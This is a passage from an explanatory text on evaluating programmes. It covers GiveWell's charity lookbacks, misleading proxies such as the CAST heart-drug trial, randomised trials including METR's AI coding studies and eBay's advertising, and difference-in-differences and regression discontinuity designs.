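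Evidence Action calls the lack of independence its primary failure. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, instead attributes most of the gap to departures from the written protocol. Both can be right, since staff who are close to a programme have more reason to stretch the rules in its favour. The remedy depends on whether the written method is sound. If it is, outsiders could follow it cheaply, but if it is biased, changing the surveyors will not be enough. In Kenya, at least one error came from the method, because the promoters' lists missed some households and so made the count of people with access too low.

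In Kenya, the number of people with access was 1.11 times the earlier estimate, which partly offset the overestimate of chlorine use. The share using chlorine was 24 percent instead of 44, or about 0.55 times the estimate. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.61, or about 40 percent fewer users than estimated. In Uganda and Malawi, Evidence Action had overestimated access as well as use, and actual use was only about a third of what it had measured.

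Crossett found no single large mistake behind the gap. She describes five or six small ones that together roughly tripled apparent use. If each error inflates the estimate by a fraction $e$, then

$$\text{estimate} = \text{truth} \times (1+e_1)(1+e_2)\cdots(1+e_n)$$

Six overestimates of 20 percent each multiply to make the estimate $1.2^6 \approx 3$ times the true value, whereas adding them would give 2.2 times. The errors are equal here only for illustration, but a reviewer could find each part of a procedure tolerable and still approve a result three times the true value. Unrelated errors often partly cancel, but many of the errors in this case came from people who wanted the programme to succeed, so they mostly pushed the estimate up.

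The independent surveys cost about 1.4 percent of the original grant. Hassenfeld thinks it was a mistake not to pay for something like them earlier, while Crossett still thinks the grant was reasonable given what GiveWell knew in 2022. The head of Fortify Health, a charity that has received money from GiveWell, posts as Tony and argues in *Impact Requires Implementation* that funders study closely whether an intervention works in trials but look much less closely at whether anyone is delivering it properly. Mark Walsh, a GiveWell researcher, replied that he agreed with the main point and that GiveWell had made 14 grants for independent monitoring since August 2025.

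Independent surveys cost money and are slow. Tony and Walsh both expect charities to keep doing most routine monitoring themselves, since the charities need to know about an empty tank or a spoiled vaccine at once. Walsh would add outside audits where GiveWell uses the data to decide on funding.

### New Incentives and the practice of looking back

By contrast, GiveWell underestimated New Incentives, a charity in northern Nigeria that gives small sums of cash to caregivers who bring children for routine vaccinations. GiveWell had expected its first $17 million to prevent 4,300 deaths. In a written lookback, it raised that estimate to 7,900 and its estimate of cost-effectiveness from 11 times the benchmark to 25 times.

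The main reason was that enrolling each child cost about $20 (GiveWell, 2025), rather than the $38 or so GiveWell had expected, so the same money reached roughly twice as many children. As New Incentives grew, it spread the cost of its central office over more children. It also looked for savings, and the Nigerian currency lost value, so each donated dollar went further. GiveWell could take credit for backing an organisation that used money well, but it could hardly take credit for the change in the exchange rate.

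The 7,900 averted deaths are an estimate. GiveWell calculated both figures from the number of children enrolled and from evidence about how much the programme and the vaccines reduce deaths, including an older randomised trial of New Incentives. If that evidence overstates the benefit, the forecast and the later estimate are both too high, but the later estimate will still be about twice the forecast. The lookback checked the cost and enrolment, but there was no new trial to test the effect on deaths. It also used New Incentives' own monitoring, the kind of evidence that had misled GiveWell about the dispensers, although counting enrolled children takes less judgement than recognising a faint pink colour.

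Cohen mainly concludes that estimates made before a grant are noisy. He remembers that New Incentives stayed close to the level GiveWell required, and thinks rejecting it would have been a mistake. An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two or three cannot distinguish a programme rated at eight times the benchmark from one rated at ten. GiveWell therefore tries to check its calculations against other evidence. For example, it compared child deaths before and after malaria-net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

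When to do a lookback depends on when the plan expected the benefits. Faller suggests looking soon after the money is spent if a charity delivers something directly, such as nets, and waiting longer if the aim was for a government to take over the programme. But while a funder waits, it may make the same mistake in other grants.

A lookback should also separate what nobody could have foreseen from what the forecaster overlooked. Adam Salisbury, who led several lookbacks at GiveWell, classes the pandemic that disrupted a pneumonia grant as unforeseeable. He classes a presidential election that delayed the rollout of a malaria vaccine in Kenya as overlooked, because election dates are known in advance.

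Salisbury has a wider reservation about written chains. Several of the grants he reviewed paid for advisers to help governments, whose priorities and leaders changed along the way, and some benefits came in ways no one had written down. He now puts less trust in a plan that predicts exactly what a ministry will do, and more in signs such as a good working relationship between the charity and the ministry. That is sensible, but it makes failure harder to recognise, since a relationship can stay excellent while nothing improves. Dated revisions to the plan are one way to allow for surprises without counting whatever happens as success.

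### When a proxy misleads

Even a perfect measurement of chlorine would not show how many children survived. Chlorine in the water is a *proxy*, something people measure in place of the outcome because it is quicker or easier to observe. The best-known warning about proxies comes from heart medicine.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, believing this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief in the United States and a few other countries. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. Only patients in whom a drug improved the proxy, by suppressing the extra beats, entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned that drug or a placebo.

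In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. A doctor who checked only the heart tracing would have thought the treatment was working, because the drugs removed the harmless-looking extra beats. The most likely explanation for the deaths is that the drugs could also set off fatal rhythms in a damaged heart.

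A simple equation shows what can go wrong. Let $\Delta P$ be the action's effect on the proxy and $\Delta Y$ its effect on the outcome. Then

$$\Delta Y = \beta\,\Delta P + \delta$$

where $\beta$ is the change in the outcome that one unit of change in the proxy causes, and $\delta$ is everything the action does to the outcome by other routes. In CAST, $\delta$ was an increase in deaths large enough to outweigh any benefit from the suppressed beats. There may have been no such benefit. A badly damaged heart can cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case the beats predict death but removing them does nothing, and $\beta$ is zero.

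Nobody in CAST had tried to make the proxy look good. When people do try, the proxy can become less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers can raise the scores by drilling pupils on old papers, which makes the scores a worse measure of what pupils know. The same worry applies to the safety benchmarks companies use to test AI models.

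Goodhart's law can apply without cheating or financial incentives. As far as anyone has reported, Evidence Action's surveyors had no bonus for finding chlorine, but their hope of finding it and a test that left room for judgement were enough to skew the results.

For a proxy to be sound, changing it must change the outcome, and the action must have no large effect on the outcome by another route. It is not enough for the proxy to rise and fall with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict version for medical trials, in which the proxy must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, but few proxies meet this standard. A more practical test is to compare several trials that measured both and see whether treatments that improved the proxy more also improved the outcome more. Blood pressure is a fairly good proxy for strokes, because several unrelated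 kinds of drug that lower it have also reduced strokes. Even so, a new drug could have a harmful side effect that the earlier ones lacked.

The people who measure the proxy should also have little to gain from a particular reading, and it should be hard to change the measurement without changing the outcome. Photographing each water test, for example, makes a false result harder to report.

Chlorine meets the first of these conditions better than suppressed heartbeats did, because randomised trials have looked at deaths among children whose families received water treatment. GiveWell pooled five such studies and estimated a 12 percent reduction in deaths among children under five, before adjusting for weaknesses in the evidence. The estimate is uncertain, and larger than the drop in diarrhoea alone would suggest. Chlorine readings can also overstate what the dispensers add. A family that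 switched to the dispenser from another treatment method will test positive, but its children gain less than those of a family that used to drink untreated water.

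## Comparing with a randomly chosen group

The trials of water treatment that GiveWell relied on were *randomised controlled trials*, meaning that families were chosen at random to get the treatment. Cabot assigned boys by coin toss, and METR assigned programming tasks by simulated coin toss. The idea is simple, but many trials are too small to detect the effect being studied, and others have problems after the random assignment.

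### Why chance removes the selection effect

The tutoring course in the earlier example did nothing, but appeared to add 30 points because the strongest pupils joined it. Suppose the school instead draws two of the four pupils' names from a hat. The six possible pairs are equally likely.

| Names drawn for the course | Their average score | Average of the other two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Omar | 75 | 45 | +30 |
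| Ruth, Lena | 65 | 55 | +10 |
| Ruth, Paul | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Omar, Lena | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Omar, Paul | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| Lena, Paul | 45 | 75 | −30 |

One of the six possible draws puts Ruth and Omar on the course together, and that draw's gap is as misleading as before. But the six gaps average zero, which is the true effect. If the course added 10 points to the score of anyone who took it, every gap would be 10 points higher and the average would be 10. Statisticians call an estimate *unbiased* when its average over all possible draws equals the true value.

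The same holds for any group. Let $D=1$ for the people drawn and $D=0$ for the rest. The gap between them splits into two parts, as it did for joiners and non-joiners:

$$E[Y(1)|D{=}1] - E[Y(0)|D{=}0] = \big(E[Y(1)|D{=}1] - E[Y(0)|D{=}1]\big) + \big(E[Y(0)|D{=}1] - E[Y(0)|D{=}0]\big)$$

The second bracket is the selection effect. Who is drawn doesn't depend on how anyone would score without the course, so $E[Y(0)|D{=}1]$ and $E[Y(0)|D{=}0]$ are equal and the bracket is zero. For the same reason, the average effect on the people drawn equals the average effect on the whole group, so the first bracket is $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$. This holds even if nobody knows which traits matter. Cabot's psychologists could match boys only on traits they had measured, but the coin toss also balanced the unmeasured traits, on average.

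The remaining error comes from chance in the draw, and it shrinks as the groups grow. With 400 pupils in the same proportions and 200 places, the gap due to chance would be within about 3 points of zero in 19 out of 20 draws.

### Whom to randomise

METR randomly assigned tasks, rather than developers, to be done with or without AI. Each developer worked both ways, so differences in speed between developers mattered less. This design assumes that using AI on one task doesn't change how long the next one takes.

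Many actions can't be divided so finely. A head teacher who changes the timetable changes it for every pupil, so a researcher would have to randomise schools. Villages are a common choice where neighbours share a well or buy from one another. The price is that people in the same village tend to resemble each other, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. If a researcher surveys $m$ people in each village and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the trial needs about

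$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With 12 people per village and a correlation of 0.1, that is 2.1 times as many. Adding villages therefore usually helps more than surveying more people in each.

A researcher can also randomise periods of time. A telephone helpline that wants to compare two scripts could toss a coin each morning and use one script all day. This method suits actions whose effects start and stop quickly. If many callers ring back the next day, Tuesday's script will affect Wednesday's results, and the helpline should use longer periods or ignore the days just after a change of script.

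### What the control group receives

A trial estimates an effect relative to whatever the control group gets. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial of a French programme that began in 2007. The labour ministry paid private agencies to help young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each graduate had a caseworker and was supposed to meet them every week. An agency earned its full fee only if its client found a job lasting more than six months and was still employed six months later.

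People in the control group stayed with the public employment service, which offered similar workshops on writing CVs and preparing for interviews. The trial therefore measured what the caseworker and the frequent meetings added to ordinary help. A control group with no help might have made the programme look better, but the ministry was already paying for ordinary help and needed to know whether to pay for more.

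The control group's treatment can also change during a trial. In July 2008 the ministry offered a separate and more profitable contract for counselling job seekers. Agencies shifted their attention to it and began enrolling people from the control group. Crépon and colleagues left out everyone who became eligible after that, because comparing the two groups no longer measured the same thing.

### Analysing people by assignment

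Only 35 percent of the French job seekers selected in the draw enrolled in the programme. Comparing those who enrolled with everyone else would bring back the selection effect. Of those who turned the programme down, 46 percent said that they had just started a job or were about to. The people who enrolled were therefore less likely to have already found a job, and the comparison would have made the programme look worse than it was.

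Researchers avoid this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the programme with everyone assigned to the control group, whatever they went on to do. This also estimates the effect of offering the programme, which is useful to the ministry because it can offer graduates help but can't make them accept it.

The effect on those who took part is a separate quantity. If the offer changes nothing for people who decline it, then

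$$\text{effect on participants} = \frac{\text{effect of assignment}}{\text{share of those assigned who took part}}$$

Of the job seekers assigned to the programme who had no work when the trial began, 43 percent enrolled. Eight months later, those assigned were 2.3 percentage points more likely than the control group in the same areas to have a fixed-term contract of more than six months. Dividing 2.3 by 0.43 gives an estimated effect of about 5.3 points for those who took part, and Crépon and colleagues' fuller calculation gives 5.4.

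### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has $n$ people in each group, and outcomes vary from person to person with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce only 5 percent of the time. They also want a good chance of finding a real effect of size $\delta$, and usually settle for 80 percent, which they call the trial's power. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

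$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, $n$ is 15.7 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, it is 15.7 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300. Because the effect is one-sixth the size, the trial has to be 36 times larger. An effect that small can still be worth having if the action is cheap and reaches millions of people.

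Low participation makes an effect harder to detect for the same reason. If 35 percent of those assigned take part, the effect of assignment is 35 percent of the effect on participants, and the trial needs about eight times as many people to detect it as it would with full participation. A charity planning a trial may do better to spend its money on getting more of those assigned to take part than on recruiting a larger sample.

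Suppose a charity's programme has a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and the charity tests it in a trial with 175 people per group. The trial has only about a 7 or 8 percent chance of a significant result, so the charity will most likely announce that it found no effect. But the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.21 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a result of exactly zero would be consistent with anything from moderate harm to an effect four times the real one.

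If the charity happens to get a significant result, that will mislead it too. Only estimates beyond 0.21 count as significant in a trial of this size, so any significant estimate must be at least four times too large. About one in ten of these estimates would also have the wrong sign.

Cabot's study had the same limitation. By 1956, 38 percent of the men without counsellors had been convicted of a serious crime. With 253 men in each group, and ignoring any precision gained from matching, the formula shows that the smallest reduction the study could reliably detect was about 12 percentage points, or nearly a third of the convictions. The study gives good reason to doubt that counselling prevented that many, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a tenth.

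A trial that "found no effect" is informative when its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude every effect that would have mattered. Readers can check this by seeing whether the smallest worthwhile effect lies outside the interval.

### eBay's advertising

Without randomisation, even a large company with plenty of data can get a very precise wrong answer. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the advertisements eBay was buying beside search results.

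Some of eBay's search advertisements appeared when people typed the company's own name, as in "ebay shoes". In 2012 eBay stopped buying these advertisements on the Yahoo and Microsoft search engines but kept buying them on Google, which served as the comparison. Unpaid links picked up 99.5 percent of the clicks that the advertisements had been getting, so most of the people who had clicked on the advertisements would have reached eBay anyway.

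For searches that didn't mention eBay, such as "used guitar", the company ran a randomised experiment. Google let advertisers choose where their advertisements appeared, so eBay stopped them for 60 days in randomly chosen areas that accounted for about 30 percent of its American traffic. The measure was the return on spending,

$$\text{return} = \frac{\text{extra revenue} - \text{cost of the advertisements}}{\text{cost of the advertisements}}$$

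| Method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression of sales on advertising | over 4,100% |
| The same, adjusted for place and date | over 1,600% |
| Experiment | −63% (95 percent confidence interval −124% to −3%) |

On the first estimate, each dollar of advertising brought in more than 40 dollars. On the experimental one, it brought in 37 cents.

The regression tested whether sales were higher where and when eBay spent more on advertising. They were, but eBay pays when somebody clicks, and people click when they want to buy something. Before Christmas, for example, both clicks and sales rise, even if the advertisements persuade nobody. Adjusting for place and date removed only part of this error, because it couldn't account for how many people in a town happened to want a guitar that day. In the experiment, eBay's decision to advertise didn't depend on how much people wanted to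 buy.

Blake and colleagues also found that the advertisements increased purchases by new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, whose buying did not change, so the average return was negative.

Marketing specialists objected that eBay had been advertising badly. Search Engine Land's *eBay's "Paid Search Is Ineffective" Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again* gives examples from an archive of early 2012, when eBay was advertising on searches for winning lottery numbers and for pink roses in a vase. This is a good reason to doubt that a more careful advertiser would get the same result, but it does not cast doubt on the estimate for eBay, since the experiment tested the advertisements the company was really buying.

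### When participants refuse or drop out

Randomisation makes a comparison fair among the people or tasks that enter the draw and stay until the end. METR's follow-up to its trial of coding tools had problems with both entry and dropout.

METR (2026) describes a new experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each. For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new ones, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. In the first trial, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

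The measured effect of AI had gone from a slowdown to a small speedup. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger and considers its own estimates unreliable. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusal more common. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

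Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would halve the time on 40 of them and make no difference on the other 60, saving her 20 percent of her time overall. If she holds back 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the 70 she submits will show a saving of only about 7 percent. That figure is correct for those 70 tasks, but it understates how much time AI would save across all 100.

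Tasks abandoned after the draw make even the comparison among submitted tasks unfair. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the ones left in the group without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would appear to save less time than it did.

The measurements had also become less reliable. Some developers now set an AI agent to work on one task and did something else while it ran, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken. Some also produced better or more thoroughly documented work in one condition than in the other.

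METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Since most of the known problems would hide a speedup, METR treats its estimates as a likely lower bound. That is reasonable, but it assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and in the first trial they badly misjudged its average effect.

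A new design could fix some of these problems. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning developers fixed tasks. It could also randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect.

Trials that follow people over time lose some of them, so they should report how many they lost from each group. In the French trial, more than 70 percent of participants answered the first survey, and the rate was only one percentage point higher among those assigned to the programme. Such a small difference makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the people lost from one group may differ from those lost from the other.

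### When the action affects the control group

The argument for randomisation also assumes that treating one person has no effect on anyone else. When it does have such a *spillover*, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the programme. Let $d$ be the programme's effect on the people it is offered to, and $s$ its effect on other people in the same place, both measured against a world without the programme. An ordinary trial estimates

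$$d - s$$

The trial overstates the programme's benefit if the programme harms the control group, which makes $s$ negative, and understates it if the programme helps that group.

Crépon and colleagues designed the French trial to measure $s$. They drew lots among 235 local areas to decide whether the programme would be offered to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible job seekers, then drew lots within each area to decide who would be offered it. The areas with no programme show what happens to job seekers when nobody nearby gets extra help. The figures below were measured eight months after the draw and cover people who were without work at the start.

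| Comparison, in percentage points | Fixed-term contract over six months | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the programme, compared with others in the same areas (*d − s*) | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Those others, compared with people in areas without the programme (*s*) | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Assigned to the programme, compared with people in areas without it (*d*) | +1.0 | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 2.5 points in long-term jobs. On these estimates, about four fifths of that gap arose because the control group did worse than it would have if no one had been helped. Employers had a limited number of vacancies, so when a caseworker helped one graduate get a job sooner, another graduate went without it.

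Crépon and colleagues also worked out the programme's total effect on jobs. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job within eight months because of the programme, but 48 of the roughly 2,300 other eligible job seekers in the same areas missed out on a job. Someone who ignored this displacement would have credited the programme with 57 jobs. The programme cost 585 euros more per participant than the ordinary service. Within a year, the participants' advantage had disappeared.

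The net loss of 12 jobs is uncertain, and the range of plausible values includes zero. The evidence for displacement is also mixed. The fall of 1.3 points was not significant, and the fall of 2.1 points was significant only at the looser 10 percent level. Displacement was clearer in places where jobs were scarce, as one would expect if people were competing for a fixed number of vacancies. It was also clearer among men, which surprised the researchers, and they have no firm explanation for it. They had no data on other job seekers, such as those without degrees, who may have lost jobs to participants too.

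Cash transfers in Kenya had the opposite effect on neighbours. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in a farming region near Lake Victoria. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports the results across 653 villages. The researchers randomly assigned groups of villages to have transfers in either two thirds or one third of their villages. In the villages chosen for transfers, every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty, was eligible.

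Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the programme. Recipients' spending had risen by roughly the same proportion. Recipients had bought more from local businesses, which then paid more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers increased local economic activity by about $2.50. A trial that compared recipients' spending with their neighbours' would have missed most of this benefit.

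Comparing whole villages would not have fully solved the problem, because businesses gained from money given out in nearby villages as well as in their own, and the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. Egger and colleagues therefore related each household's spending to the amount of cash given out at various distances. A statistical rule led them to count only the money given out within two kilometres for almost all outcomes. If money from further away also helped, even the households they used for comparison gained, and the estimates are somewhat too low.

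The finding casts doubt on earlier studies too. GiveDirectly, which has an interest in the answer, has asked whether the control villages in its other trials were less isolated from the cash than researchers had thought. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) reports that GiveDirectly's main programme is three to four times more cost-effective than GiveWell had estimated, and *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) gives spillovers and health benefits as the main reasons. GiveWell still expects the programmes it funds to do at least twice as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's, so the new estimate did not change its grants.

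One of the study's five researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly. The team described its main analyses in advance and used its own surveyors. These steps limit how much anyone's hopes could have influenced the result, but a second study by people with no connection to the charity would be useful.

### Whether it is fair to draw lots

Many programmes can't afford to help everyone who needs it, so some people would go without even if there were no trial. This weakens the most common ethical objection to randomised trials, which is that they deny help to people who need it. GiveDirectly, for example, could not have paid every poor household in Kenya. A draw gives each eligible village a known chance of being chosen, while officials may favour villages they know. If a programme will eventually reach everyone, the draw can decide who gets it first. Mexico did this with its Progresa cash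 payments in the late 1990s, starting in 320 randomly chosen villages and adding another 186 later.

The objection also assumes that the help works. Cabot's counsellors would have felt sorry for the boys whom the coin toss left without help, but no later study has shown that those boys were worse off. In CAST, the heart patients who received a placebo fared better than those who received the drugs. Until somebody has tested a programme, it may be unclear which group is better off.

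It is wrong to withhold a treatment for the sake of a trial when good evidence already shows that it works. Researchers can instead give everyone the established treatment and randomise who gets something extra, as the French trial did. They can also help the neediest people without a draw and randomise only among borderline cases, although the result will then apply only to those cases. And they can agree in advance to end a trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

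Consent is harder to arrange when there are spillovers. The French job seekers who lost out to participants had not agreed to bear that risk, and most would never have known about it. The same would have been true if the ministry had introduced the programme everywhere. More people might then have lost out, and nobody could have measured their losses.

### Carrying a result elsewhere

A random draw ensures a fair comparison only among those who took part in it, so a result that is correct for one company may not hold for another. In 2017 Decio Coviello, Uri Gneezy and Lorenz Goette published the results of a test similar to eBay's at Edmunds, an American website for car buyers. When Edmunds stopped advertising against searches for its own name, it lost more than half of the traffic that those advertisements had brought in, whereas eBay had lost almost none. One likely reason is that a customer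 looking for eBay will scroll past a competitor's advertisement to find it, while someone looking for car prices may be happy with the first site that appears.

Knowing how an effect came about therefore helps in judging whether it will hold somewhere new. In Kenya, Egger and colleagues suspect that local businesses had time and equipment to spare. The average business outside farming had about two customers an hour, so its owner could serve more without hiring anyone or raising prices. In a town where the shops were already busy, the same cash might mostly push up prices, and the neighbours could end up worse off. GiveWell (2018) had found that earlier research on other cash programmes pointed to negative spillovers. When it paid for a longer follow-up of the Kenyan study, GiveWell said in *University of California, Berkeley* that it was highly uncertain whether the spillover results would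 apply elsewhere.

The scale of a programme can matter as much as its location. Suppose nearly everyone in a small trial takes part, and a ministry then offers the same help nationally, expecting a third of people to accept. Crépon and colleagues point out that the average benefit would be less than a third as large, because people who turn the offer down will still face more competition from those who accept.

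Someone who wants to use a trial's result from elsewhere can often check part of it locally without repeating the trial. A new trial of chlorine's effect on child deaths in Uganda and Malawi would have needed an enormous sample, but GiveWell could pay for surveys of how many households there used the dispensers.

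## Comparing when nothing was randomised

Many evaluations begin after an action is over, or concern something that nobody would agree to assign at random, such as a prison sentence. The evaluator then has to find people who didn't receive the action and argue that their outcomes show what would have happened without it to those who did. The main designs rely on different arguments, so they go wrong in different ways.

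### Matching

A matching study pairs each person who got the treatment with a similar person who didn't, and compares their outcomes. It assumes that the selection effect disappears among people with the same recorded traits, $X$:

$$E[Y(0)\mid D{=}1, X] = E[Y(0)\mid D{=}0, X]$$

Economists call this kind of condition *unconfoundedness*. Once we know a woman's age, schooling and past earnings, knowing whether she joined a training course must not help us predict what she would have earned without the course.

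Matching also requires every kind of person who got the treatment to appear among those who didn't, a condition that *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) calls overlap. The tutoring example lacks overlap. Both strong pupils joined and both weak ones stayed away, so neither joiner has a match.

Exact matches become scarce as the list of traits grows, since ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 kinds of person. Researchers therefore often match on the *propensity score*, which is the probability that someone with given traits gets the treatment. Two people who each had a 30 percent chance of enrolling can form a pair even if one is older and the other has more schooling. If unconfoundedness holds, matching on this score removes the bias just as matching on every trait would.

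Nobody can test unconfoundedness directly, but a *placebo test* can cast doubt on it. The researcher repeats the comparison with an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected, such as earnings in the year before the course. If the trainees already earned less than their matches, something other than the course separates the two groups. Often the difference is unrecorded, such as how badly a person wants a new job. eBay's regressions failed because they could not adjust for how much people already wanted to buy.

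### Difference-in-differences

Suppose some districts start a vaccination programme and others do not. The table gives the percentage of children vaccinated.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with the programme | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Other districts | 42 | 50 | +8 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points. Looking only at the districts with the programme would give an estimate of 15 points, and comparing the two groups only at the end would give 5.

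The calculation assumes that without the programme both groups would have changed by the same amount. The first group would then have gone from 40 to 48, so the programme accounts for the remaining rise from 48 to 55. The groups can start at different levels, as they do here.

Earlier years provide a check on the assumption. If both groups gained 8 points over the previous period, the assumption looks reasonable. If the districts with the programme gained 11 points while the others gained 8, they were already gaining 3 points more, and the programme's effect may be only 4. Even if the earlier trends were the same, the assumption can still fail, because something else may change when the programme starts.

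Comparisons often mislead when people seek help after a bad year. Earnings tend to fall just before people enter job training, a pattern economists call Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Earnings would have partly recovered without the training, so comparing trainees with people who had an ordinary year makes that recovery look like an effect of the training. This is another case of regression to the mean.

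Evaluators can also use the design informally. GiveWell paid a charity to help Tanzania's government keep the antibiotic amoxicillin in stock, and the share of health facilities that had it rose from about 50 percent in 2017 to about 90 percent in 2022. Stocks of paracetamol and other medicines that the grant did not target also rose, but more slowly. GiveWell takes the difference as some evidence that the grant worked. But the government had asked for help with amoxicillin, so it might have put more effort into that drug than into the others even without the grant.

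### The malaria-net campaigns in Congo

GiveWell made a comparison without randomisation in its lookback on a 2023 grant for insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Campaigns there hand out nets in one province after another, and the nets wear out quickly. Just after a campaign, more than 80 percent of babies in their first year sleep under a net, but three years later only about 20 percent do. Children's protection therefore depends heavily on how recently their province had a campaign.

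Steven Brownstone, a researcher at GiveWell, used a national survey from 2023 and 2024 in which women listed their children's births and deaths. He compared children in the same province who were born at different times relative to a campaign to distribute mosquito nets. He counted children born shortly before a campaign as unprotected until it arrived and as protected from then on. Parents are unlikely to have biased the comparison by planning births around the campaigns, since even GiveWell, which helps pay for the nets, cannot predict the dates well.

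In April 2026 Brownstone put the fall in children's risk of dying from any cause at 27 percent, with a confidence interval of 8 to 32 percent. That interval is oddly lopsided, because an interval from this kind of model normally extends roughly as far above the estimate as below it. One of these three figures may be a mistake. GiveWell has since spoken of a fall of about 25 percent.

A smaller estimate appeared in August. GiveWell's footnotes to *Our Largest Grant To Date* report that mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16 percent) lower among children born in the year after a campaign. The interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so it includes zero. But a joint test of all the groups of children born after a campaign found a significant difference.

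The smaller figure is also easier to believe. GiveWell's own model predicts that nets cut malaria deaths by 28 percent in the first year. Malaria may account for up to half of child deaths in the areas GiveWell studied, so child deaths from all causes should fall by at most about 14 percent. A fall of 27 percent would be nearly twice that.

The August analysis follows *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality* (Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues, 2019), a study of Congo's campaigns of 2009 to 2013. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing the gap in mortality between older and younger children in provinces that had received nets with the same gap in provinces still waiting. It found no clear effect across all rural areas. In the half of the rural sample where conditions most favoured malaria, child mortality fell by 3.7 percentage points, or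 41 percent, with an interval from about 14 to 67 percent.

Restricting the sample makes sense, because nets can save few lives where there is little malaria. But researchers who try several subsets can find an effect by chance. GiveWell applied the same restriction to newer data and got a much smaller estimate. This is a fairer test, because GiveWell took the restriction from someone else's study.

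The main threat is anything else that changed with the campaigns. If health workers brought medicines or vaccines to the same provinces in the same months, lives saved by those would be wrongly attributed to the nets. Dolan and colleagues could not rule this out, although they found that use of malaria drugs and visits for feverish children had not risen where the use of nets rose most. Deaths were also not already falling faster in the provinces about to receive nets. Fighting could also bias the result, because it can both delay a campaign and cause child deaths unrelated to a lack of nets.

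GiveWell used its analysis, along with other evidence, to support its largest grant ever, $276 million for more nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that an independent researcher has repeated the analysis and that GiveWell is reviewing the results. The full analysis was still unpublished in August 2026.

### Regression discontinuity

GiveWell also compared households near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Neighbours on the two sides should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the border probably comes from the nets. This is a form of *regression discontinuity*, which more often uses a cutoff score than a border.

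Imagine a college that admits everyone who scores at least 60 on an entrance test. Applicants with 59 and 60 are almost alike, and one lucky guess may separate them. Two years later all the applicants take the same exam. Those who only just got in average 56, and those who only just missed average 52, so the college appears to have added 4 points. In general, for a cutoff $c$ on a score $x$, the estimate is

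$$\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x]$$

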